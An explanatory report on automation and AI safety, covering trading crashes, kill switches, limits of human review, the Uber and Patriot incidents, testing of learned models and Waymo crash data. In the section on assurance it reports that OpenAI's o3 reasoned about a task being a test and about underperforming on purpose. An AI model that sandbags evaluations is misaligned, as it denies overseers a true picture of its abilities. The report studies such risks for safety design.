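Unlike the Knight failure, in which one firm's software went wrong, the Flash Crash involved programs at many firms reacting to one another. US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010). MarketWatch published an edited summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

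Markets were already falling that afternoon because of the European debt crisis. A mutual fund company then used an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Minis (futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

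| Time (p.m.) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders rapidly buy and resell contracts among themselves, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises, then begins to recover |
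| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |

High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. As these firms traded contracts with each other, trading volume rose, and the selling program responded by selling faster. But the extra volume did not mean there were more willing buyers. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts and bought only about 200 more than they sold. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, concluded from trading records that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by trading ahead of slower participants.

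A five-second pause is too short for anyone to work out what is happening in a market. According to the regulators' staff, the pause relieved some of the selling pressure and let more buyers come forward. The selling program kept running. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, and it sold the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes afterward, while prices rose. It sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, which suggests that the lack of buyers mattered more than the pace of selling.

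One crash cannot show what would have happened without the pause, since low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. The recovery was also incomplete. According to the futures trade association FIA, CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before.

The fund's selling program, Knight's software and the software involved in the AWS outage of October 2025 all followed rules that programmers had written, so none of these cases shows how learned models behave at speed. They are still relevant to AI because harm per minute does not depend on how software reaches its decisions. However, a learned component could make faults take longer to detect. Knight could have found its fault by comparing the orders entering its program with those leaving it, but a model's judgements may have no such simple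 check. For AI agents, Srivastava and Sah recommend human approval at individual steps and automatic interruptions, but they have not tested these measures on deployed agents.

### Circuit breakers, rate limits and kill switches

A circuit breaker automatically suspends a system when some measurement crosses a threshold, and lets it resume after a pause or an inspection. It can reduce the time to detect and decide to almost nothing, but only if the measurement changes soon after the harm begins and the fault pushes it past the threshold. US markets already had market-wide circuit breakers in May 2010, but none triggered when the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points. Knight limited how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but the limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including all 212 orders behind the accident.

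A circuit breaker also has to cover every route by which the activity can continue. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on, and regulators initially suspected that this had made matters worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule requiring all US exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The right length of pause depends on what has to happen during it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that a committee advising the two regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event.

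A rate limit caps the number or value of actions in a given period. It restricts the harm even from faults that nobody has detected. Rearranging the formula gives the highest safe rate:

**Maximum actions per minute = tolerable harm ÷ (harm per action × minutes to detect, decide and halt)**

If Knight could have tolerated a loss of $1 million and its staff needed ten minutes to respond, the limit would have been about 870 trades a minute, around 1% of the rate on 1 August. But the program normally handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so this limit might have blocked legitimate business. It would have been better to limit the difference between the number of shares customers ordered and the number the program bought or sold for them. The fault would have exceeded that limit almost immediately, however busy the market was.

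Rate limits fail if the fault can raise them. The mutual fund's program had a limit of sorts, 9% of recent trading volume, but its own sales helped set off trading that increased the volume and so raised the limit. Kirilenko and colleagues object to limits on high-frequency trading because they expect firms to pass the costs on to other investors. They prefer short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening.

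A kill switch lets a person shut a system down at once. It shortens only the time needed to halt the system, so someone still has to notice the problem and have the authority to act. The switch also has to keep working when the system it controls malfunctions. Knight Capital automatically shut down some trading strategies when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss, but it had no procedure for halting its order program when the program behaved abnormally.

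Operators need to decide in advance when to use a kill switch, because waiting for a diagnosis can cost far more than a false alarm. Suppose disconnecting for ten minutes costs a broker $1 million in lost business, while letting a fault like Knight's run for ten more minutes costs $102 million. Disconnecting is then cheaper on average if the chance of a real fault is above about 1%.

### When stopping is dangerous

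By the same calculation, it can be better to keep a system running if other people depend on it. During the Flash Crash, many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but when many firms paused at once and some then withdrew from the market, sellers could not find buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator later cancelled these trades, but physical harm can rarely be undone in this way.

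Williams and Yampolskiy rate a system as hard to correct if it has to keep running and nothing can take its place. An AI system that controls ventilators in an intensive care ward would be an example, because switching it off without a replacement could kill patients. Such a system needs a safe fallback as well as an off switch. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an AI-controlled helicopter that switches to hovering if it flies too fast or too close to the ground. Cutting the engine would also stop the AI system, but it would crash the helicopter.

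Returning to an earlier version of the software can also be unsafe. Knight did this and spread the fault to seven more servers. Handing the work back to people is safe only if they can do it at the required speed. Some firms returned to manual trading during the Flash Crash, but trading volume had risen nearly tenfold and their staff could keep up with only some of the shares they usually handled. A rehearsal on a quiet day would not have revealed this problem, so operators need to test a fallback at the volumes they expect in an emergency.

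## Limited human review

Staff may be unable to keep up with an AI system in normal operation too, not only in an emergency. Human review is limited when people check too few of a system's actions, or check them too superficially, to catch its mistakes before they do harm. This can happen even if a person signs off every action, because "human oversight" can mean four different things:

- **Approval.** Does a person have to approve an action before it takes effect?
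- **Time.** Does that person have long enough to check it properly?
- **Understanding.** Can they tell from what they see whether the action is right?
- **Control.** Can they change the outcome if it is wrong?

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to recommend whose payments to stop, and a clerk has to approve each recommendation. The clerk may have only 20 seconds per case. Even with an hour per case, the clerk may see only a risk score of 87 and have no way to check it. A clerk who can see that the score is wrong may still approve the recommendation if managers punish staff for disagreeing with the software.

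### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop if each action needs their approval, and on the loop if actions go ahead unless the person intervenes. The US Army's Patriot air defence system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, can work either way. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless an operator halts it. The Army used automatic mode against ballistic missiles because they arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception.

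During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, one of them a British Tornado, killing three aircrew. The Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide whether the Tornado was a bomber coming home or an Iraqi missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). Commanders then kept launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a launch, which in effect put a person back in the loop.

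The other aircraft, a US Navy F-18, was lost under this new arrangement. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The officer had approval and control over the launchers, but Hawley writes that he either did not know his order would make one fire or forgot it under pressure.

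The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic and that operators had learned in training to trust the software. This encouraged automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system more than its reliability warrants. By Hawley's count, Patriot units had 11 engagements and shot down coalition aircraft in two of them, or almost one in five. The error rate looks far lower when measured per flight, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or about 20,000 for each aircraft shot down. But an operator deciding whether to believe an alarm needs to know how often alarms are wrong, which can be far more often than the error rate per flight.

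The incidents do not show how much automation bias contributed by itself. The Defense Science Board also blamed unreliable friend-or-foe equipment and poor communication between air defence systems, and it said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Even so, people had relevant knowledge that the software did not use. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of testing, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft had to be American or British.

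An Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Manual operation would work better against aircraft than against ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for it. Hawley thinks the main problem is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence a decision to fire. The Defense Science Board also recommended giving operators more control over major actions, which would require new software, displays and training.

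### How much staff can review

A simple calculation shows whether an organisation has enough reviewers:

**Share of actions staff can review = (reviewers × review minutes per person per day) ÷ (actions per day × minutes per proper review)**

Suppose an insurer's AI system settles 6,000 claims a day and a proper check takes 10 minutes. Checking every claim would take 1,000 hours a day. Twenty reviewers working six hours each can check 720 claims, or 12% of the total. If the insurer requires them to approve every claim, they have 72 seconds for each one. To check every claim properly, the insurer would have to hire 147 more reviewers or limit the system to 720 claims a day.

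The insurer could also carefully check a random 12% of claims. If a careful check catches 90% of errors, this would catch about 11% of all errors. Spending 72 seconds on every claim would catch more unless the reviewers were very careless. But the careful sample would let the insurer estimate how often the system errs, which hurried approvals would not. The sample would catch more errors if the insurer could pick the claims most likely to be wrong instead of choosing at random.

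*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. This average covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

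Human review became less common and less thorough, while AI tools took over much of the checking:

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The pull requests also got longer, from a median of 35 lines to 61. If reading time grows with length, each reviewer's workload rose roughly three and a half times. Reviewers were about as likely to look at a pull request labelled as AI-written as at one without that label by the same author in the same month. This suggests that the volume of work, rather than special trust in AI, made human review less common.

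The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that this measure would miss many defects and hard-to-maintain code. Their results also cannot show what would have happened if human review had declined without AI review replacing it.

Public software projects record even less review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted pull requests written by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone except their author. Someone may have read these changes without leaving a comment, and the people who use AI most may work on projects that review less anyway. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*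 (2026) found that review rates across 224 organisations were typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Reviewers with plenty of time may still stop looking carefully if they almost never find anything wrong. Suppose the insurer hires enough people to spend 10 minutes on each claim, so that each reviewer checks 36 claims a day. If the system gets one claim in 100 wrong, a reviewer sees an error about every three days. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, a reviewer sees one about every 278 working days, which is more than a year. Until then, approving claims unread gives the same results as reading them carefully. The reviewer's manager cannot tell from the records whether the claims were read, because careful and careless reviewers both approve everything.

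In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summarised research on how well people monitor automation. Studies of air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial monitoring all found that people do this poorly. People are also worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

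Reviewers who get used to correct answers may catch fewer errors, which can cancel out much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and reviewers catch 90% of them, leaving 10. A new version makes only 10 errors, but reviewers now catch only 15% of them, leaving 8.5. The model makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that go uncaught falls by only 15%. Srivastava and Sah's formula for expected loss would not capture this effect, because in it the chance of a failure doing harm depends on the level of automation and not on how often failures occur.

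Anthropic, an AI company, tested how well people review the actions of Claude Code, its AI agent for programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users fail to check them. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for coding work, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring.

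The testers stopped only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers stopped six of the 116 that it let through, so adding human review to the automatic check would have raised the share stopped to only 89.6%.

Anthropic has an interest in these results, because it published them to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. The decline during sessions may be partly because people who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth sooner. But 13.6% is so low that real users could do several times better and still miss most dangerous commands. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that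 skips the requests altogether.

Other organisations can test their reviewers in the same way, by planting errors among real cases and catching any that the reviewers approve before those errors take effect. If the insurer planted an error in one claim in 100, each reviewer would see one about every three days. This would measure what share of errors reviewers catch and give them a reason to keep looking. If the insurer stopped planting errors, the reviewers might become less careful again, so the measured rate would no longer be reliable.

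### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was "on the loop", meaning that she did not have to approve the car's movements, but Uber expected her to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to apply emergency braking if it could no longer prevent a crash, and to leave such situations to the operator. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. According to its report, the operator was streaming a video on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before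 the impact.

The operator had a clear view, a steering wheel and brakes, and just enough time to intervene. She had also completed a three-week training programme and driven the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which means monitoring an automated system poorly, usually because it seldom fails.

Drivers of ordinary cars look at their phones too, so a single crash cannot show how much the automation contributed. But Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it seldom checked the video from inside its cars.

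Uber had removed two other safeguards. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one so that it could test more cars. It also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

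When Uber resumed testing, it put two operators in each car, left Volvo's braking system on, and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. The braking system can still help if both operators miss the danger.

### Untrained users

Arnold and Toner group untrained users with distracted ones, but the two groups need different safeguards. The operator in Tempe knew what to look for but was not looking. An untrained user may look carefully and still not recognise an error. In the skin cancer scenario, people use the app because they can't judge a mole themselves, so they can't tell when the app is wrong. More time would not help them, but having a doctor examine the mole would.

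Training in how to operate a system may not be enough if it leaves out how the system fails. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, operators at a chemical plant rely on a model to determine when it is safe to leave the exhaust vents open. A windstorm disrupts the plant's sensors, but the model keeps classifying conditions as safe, so the operators leave the vents open and a cloud of chlorine gas escapes towards the city. The operators probably knew about the storm. If they had also learned that the model depended on those sensors, they could have closed the vents until someone checked the readings.

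Training can even increase automation bias, as it did when Patriot operators were taught to trust the software. Hawley argues that the Army failed to prepare crews to supervise an automated system, which is a different job from operating a system by hand. One Army general described the difficulty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Safety or blame

Some critics argue that requiring human review can give people responsibility for an AI system without giving them real control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for an accident as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the intended oversight.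 In his view, the policies create a false sense of security and allow agencies and software vendors to avoid responsibility.

The loss of the F-18 fits Elish's description. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted. He accused the board of hindsight bias and pointed out that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The Tempe crash fits less well, because the operator could have braked. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to address complacency as contributing factors.

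A false sense of security can be expensive even if nobody is blamed unfairly. The savings from human review in Srivastava and Sah's lending example depend on reviewers catching 85% of failures. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the expected monthly loss would be $1,296,000, slightly more than in the automated version. The lender's reviewers might do much better, because checking loans differs from checking computer commands. But the lender cannot know whether the reviewers are worth their cost until it measures how many failures they catch.

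The objection to relying on human review is weaker when decisions are slow and reversible, because reviewers have time to investigate and someone can still correct the errors they miss. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. This suggests that people engage more when they review a whole plan before the work begins. However, they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the figure does not show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

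Slow, reversible decisions still need enough reviewers. Code changes can wait for approval, and developers can often undo them, but human review at the company He and colleagues studied became less thorough as the volume grew. Someone also has to discover an error before anyone can reverse it. A benefits office can restore a payment it stopped by mistake, but by then the claimant may have lost their home.

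Green proposes that agencies should have to show evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Planting errors for reviewers to catch could provide some of this evidence, as long as reviewers have their usual workload and do not know when the test is taking place. They would probably catch more errors than usual if they had extra time or expected a test.

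## Reliance on learned components

Planting errors to test reviewers works only if someone knows what the system's errors look like. This is harder when the system relies on a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include the model that looks for tumours in a hospital's scans and the language model inside an AI agent.

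### Rules and training

Suppose a boiler's control program closes the gas valve when the temperature passes 90°C. The rule is also a specification, a written statement of what the program should do. It makes testing easy because it divides thousands of possible temperatures into two groups, so an engineer can learn most of what matters by trying a few values on either side of 90°C.

Developers train a model to detect tumours using scans that doctors have labelled, rather than writing rules for what a tumour looks like. A training program adjusts millions of numbers inside the model until its answers mostly match the labels. Those numbers determine what the model does, but engineers cannot read them as rules, so they don't know where the model's answer will change or which cases to test. They also cannot test every case. Even for images of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, there are 2^784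 possibilities, a number with 237 digits. Arnold and Toner note that companies often check a small sample of a model's decisions by hand, which may show that it behaves acceptably on average but gives no confidence about extreme cases.

Large conventional programs are also too complicated to test exhaustively, and Knight Capital's staff did not foresee what their old code would do. But investigators could trace Knight's loss to a counter that programmers had moved seven years earlier, whereas a model's error rarely has such a clear origin.

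The errors can also be hard for people to anticipate. Williams and Yampolskiy describe image classifiers that give the wrong answer after someone changes a single pixel. They cite Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that classifiers rely partly on patterns that help identify objects but that people cannot see. Developers can train a classifier to ignore these patterns, but this makes it less accurate. A tester who picks images that look difficult to a person may therefore miss the ones that are difficult for the model.

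The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar unevenness in general-purpose AI. In February 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in a picture. Newer models may have closed that gap, but it is still unsafe to assume that a model that does the hard part of a job well can also do the easy part. Employers can usually make that assumption about a human employee.

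### Robustness, specification and assurance

Arnold and Toner's three kinds of failure correspond to different things that can go wrong between training a model and using it.

Unfamiliar inputs caused a robustness failure in a well-known experiment. Researchers put a few small stickers on stop signs, and advanced computer vision systems stopped recognising them. The researchers designed the stickers to cause this error, so the experiment does not show how often dirt or graffiti would do the same. But developers who test only with random disturbances can miss serious weaknesses. Williams and Yampolskiy describe work by Uesato and colleagues, who deliberately searched for conditions that would make a trained system fail and found some that would almost never have come up by chance.

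Social media companies ran into a specification failure when they built algorithms to recommend engaging posts, because conspiracy theories and hate speech turned out to be very engaging. The companies have had to keep patching the algorithms. A more accurate model of what holds people's attention would not have solved the problem, because it would have promoted the same posts.

Assurance, or people's ability to monitor and control a system, depends partly on tests before release. Developers assume that a model will behave the same way after release, but Bengio and colleagues report that this assumption has become less safe because models more often distinguish tests from real use. In one test, evaluators gave OpenAI's o3 model a set of questions and information suggesting that a high score could lead to the removal of some of its abilities. The model's written reasoning included the possibility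 that the task might be a test and the option of doing badly on purpose. Nobody was harmed, so this was a missing safeguard rather than an accident. But a developer who relied on such a score could release a model without knowing what it can do.

### How much testing a rare failure needs

Even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, it takes a great deal of testing to show that a failure is rare. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one use does not affect the next. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p, n has to be large enough that a system with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

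**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p**

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it happens less than once in a million uses takes about 3 million.

Someone also has to check each test for errors. Suppose a hospital wants to show that a model for setting drug doses makes a dangerous error in fewer than one prescription in a million. If a pharmacist needs 10 minutes to check each dose, checking 3 million doses would take 500,000 hours. Twenty pharmacists working six hours each working day would need about 17 years.

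Kalra and Paddock applied the calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. Crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. With p set at that rate per mile, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 4.7/p, or 435 million miles. Ladkin (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, that aerospace researchers had published similar work almost 25 years before the report.

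A clean record over 275 million miles would show only that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far the cars would have to drive to answer more demanding questions:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
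| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes a long time because it requires data on about 96 deaths. The safer the cars are, the further they must drive before that many people die. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety through test driving alone, and recommended adding simulation, focused tests and pilot projects.

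Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has used simulation in this way. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each human driver with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests let developers study rare events without waiting for them to happen. But crashes caused by people may not include the situations in which software is most likely to fail.

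### When the conditions or the software change

The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used, breaks this assumption. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. A million tests without a failure, all with the coin in its usual place, would have put the estimated failure rate below three in a million, but the agent would still have failed once the coin moved.

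A partial change in conditions can also make a test record misleading. Suppose a driverless fleet covers 275 million miles without a death, but only 1% of those miles are in fog. The cars may be safe in fog, but 2.75 million foggy miles without a death are also compatible with a death rate in fog of up to 109 per 100 million miles. If the company moves the fleet to a city where 30% of driving is in fog, the overall rate could be as high as 33 deaths per 100 million miles, 30 times the limit that the test seemed to establish.

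Long periods of steady operation can themselves cause failures. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "bursting", a problem engineers encountered in the 1970s and 1980s in controllers that kept adjusting themselves to the machinery they ran. Under steady conditions, the controller received too little varied data to keep its settings accurate, so they slowly drifted. After a long stretch of normal operation, it would suddenly begin to oscillate. The oscillation supplied the varied data it needed, and it settled down again.

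Software updates raise a similar difficulty. The safety engineer Phil Koopman warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that every update, like every change in the surroundings, may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo's published totals suggest that its cars drove about 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. If Waymo released new software every week and could not count earlier miles, it could show only that each version's death rate was below about 75 per 100 million miles, nearly 70 times the human rate.

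Discarding all the miles driven on earlier software would usually be too strict, because most updates leave much of the system unchanged. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, as researchers have long done when studying technologies such as automatic emergency braking, and tests each new version separately before using it. This is reasonable if those tests would catch an update that made the cars worse. That is hard to guarantee with a learned component, because retraining a model to correct one behaviour can unintentionally alter others.

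### Average ability and reliability

AI agents have improved quickly at long tasks, but they can still fail too often to be relied on. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It calls this the model's time horizon. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR's 2026 estimates put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and the 80% horizon at about 3 hours. By these estimates, the model can complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two working days, but fails at about one in five of those that take three hours. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours.

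Cutting the task length from 16 hours to 3 raises the odds of success from 1:1 (50%) to 4:1 (80%). As a rough extrapolation, if each further cut by the same factor quadrupled the odds again, they would reach 16:1 at about 34 minutes and 99:1 (99%) at about 4 minutes. The last figure is especially uncertain because it lies far from the two measurements. Even a 99% success rate means one failure in 100 tasks, which is far too many if each failure could kill someone.

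The tasks that AI agents can complete reliably are quickly getting longer. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. An inspector who relies on last year's failure rate may therefore overestimate how likely an agent is to fail at a given task. But if the operator has also started giving the agent longer tasks, the overall failure rate may not have fallen.

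The same success rate can also describe two quite different agents. One has an 80% chance of success each time it attempts any task. Another always succeeds at 80% of tasks and always fails at the rest. Running every task ten times would tell them apart:

| | Success varies from run to run | Success depends on the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks with ten successes in ten runs | 11% | 80% |
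| Tasks completed within three attempts | 99% | 80% |

Retrying helps the first agent if someone can recognise a failed attempt and the agent did no damage during it, for instance by taking actions beyond the task. Retrying does not help the second agent, but the operator can learn which tasks it fails at and give them to people. Real agents probably fall somewhere between the two. An operator who knows only an agent's average success rate cannot tell which safeguard will work, so testers should repeat each task before deployment and report how much the results vary.

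### Driverless and human crash rates

A learned component that has no written specification and has not been exhaustively tested may still be safer than the person it replaces, because human drivers have no specification or exhaustive testing either. Driverless cars, which use learned components to recognise their surroundings, provide the best evidence that this can happen.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the areas where its cars drive most. Over 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to June 2026, it counts about 183 crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected of human drivers. It counts about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the expected 58. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

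These are Waymo's own figures, but the company publishes the data behind them and has put its methods through peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo staff in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention, covered the first 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller reduction, with Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police 68% below that of human drivers, as Jang (2026) reports in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*.

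Insurance claims suggest that only a small part of the difference comes from the better safety equipment in newer cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving the latest models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

Empty cars are a more serious complication. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a car with no passenger to injure. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. These percentages do not measure how often cars crash. Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It adds that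 airbags, which go off whether or not the car is empty, deployed in 82% fewer crashes. Empty seats alone do not easily explain that reduction.

Koopman raises a different objection, that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering human baseline. An average that includes drunk and distracted drivers is a low standard for someone who drives sober and pays attention. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, unimpaired drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But the average is arguably the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, since the taxis would replace trips by all kinds of drivers.

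Waymo's record does not carry over to other companies or conditions. The company's comparison leaves out motorways, and the cities where it operates have little snow. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) found that driverless cars run by Cruise, a rival company, had a higher crash rate than Waymo's in San Francisco, though each company had driven only about a million driverless miles or fewer. A system that is safe on average can also perform badly in particular conditions. Abdel-Aty and Ding, whose 2024 study Jang summarises, found that automated vehicles were less likely than human drivers to crash in most situations, but more than five times as likely at dawn or dusk. Their data mixed driverless cars with cars that only assist a human driver, so the result may not apply to Waymo.

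### When reliance raises the risk

Waymo's software also works inside a system designed to contain its errors. The company limits where the cars operate, tests each version before release, and has staff who can give a car extra information in unusual situations. A learned component without these safeguards is riskier, even if the model is equally good.

A fallback can do the work of an enormous amount of testing. Suppose the hospital with the dosing model adds a program that blocks any dose above a fixed limit for the patient's weight and kidney function. The hospital runs 30,000 clean tests of the model, which show that it makes a dangerous error in fewer than one prescription in 10,000. It then plants 300 dangerous doses, and the program blocks all of them, which shows that it misses fewer than one in 100. Together these results suggest that fewer than one dangerous dose in a million would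 reach a patient. The pharmacists could finish the checks in about two months instead of 17 years. (Each result holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90%.)

The multiplication is valid only if the fallback is no more likely to miss the model's real errors than the planted ones. A program that blocks excessive doses will not catch a dangerously low one. If the model and the program both read the patient's weight from the same faulty record, both can fail at once. A second learned model may also make the same mistakes as the first.

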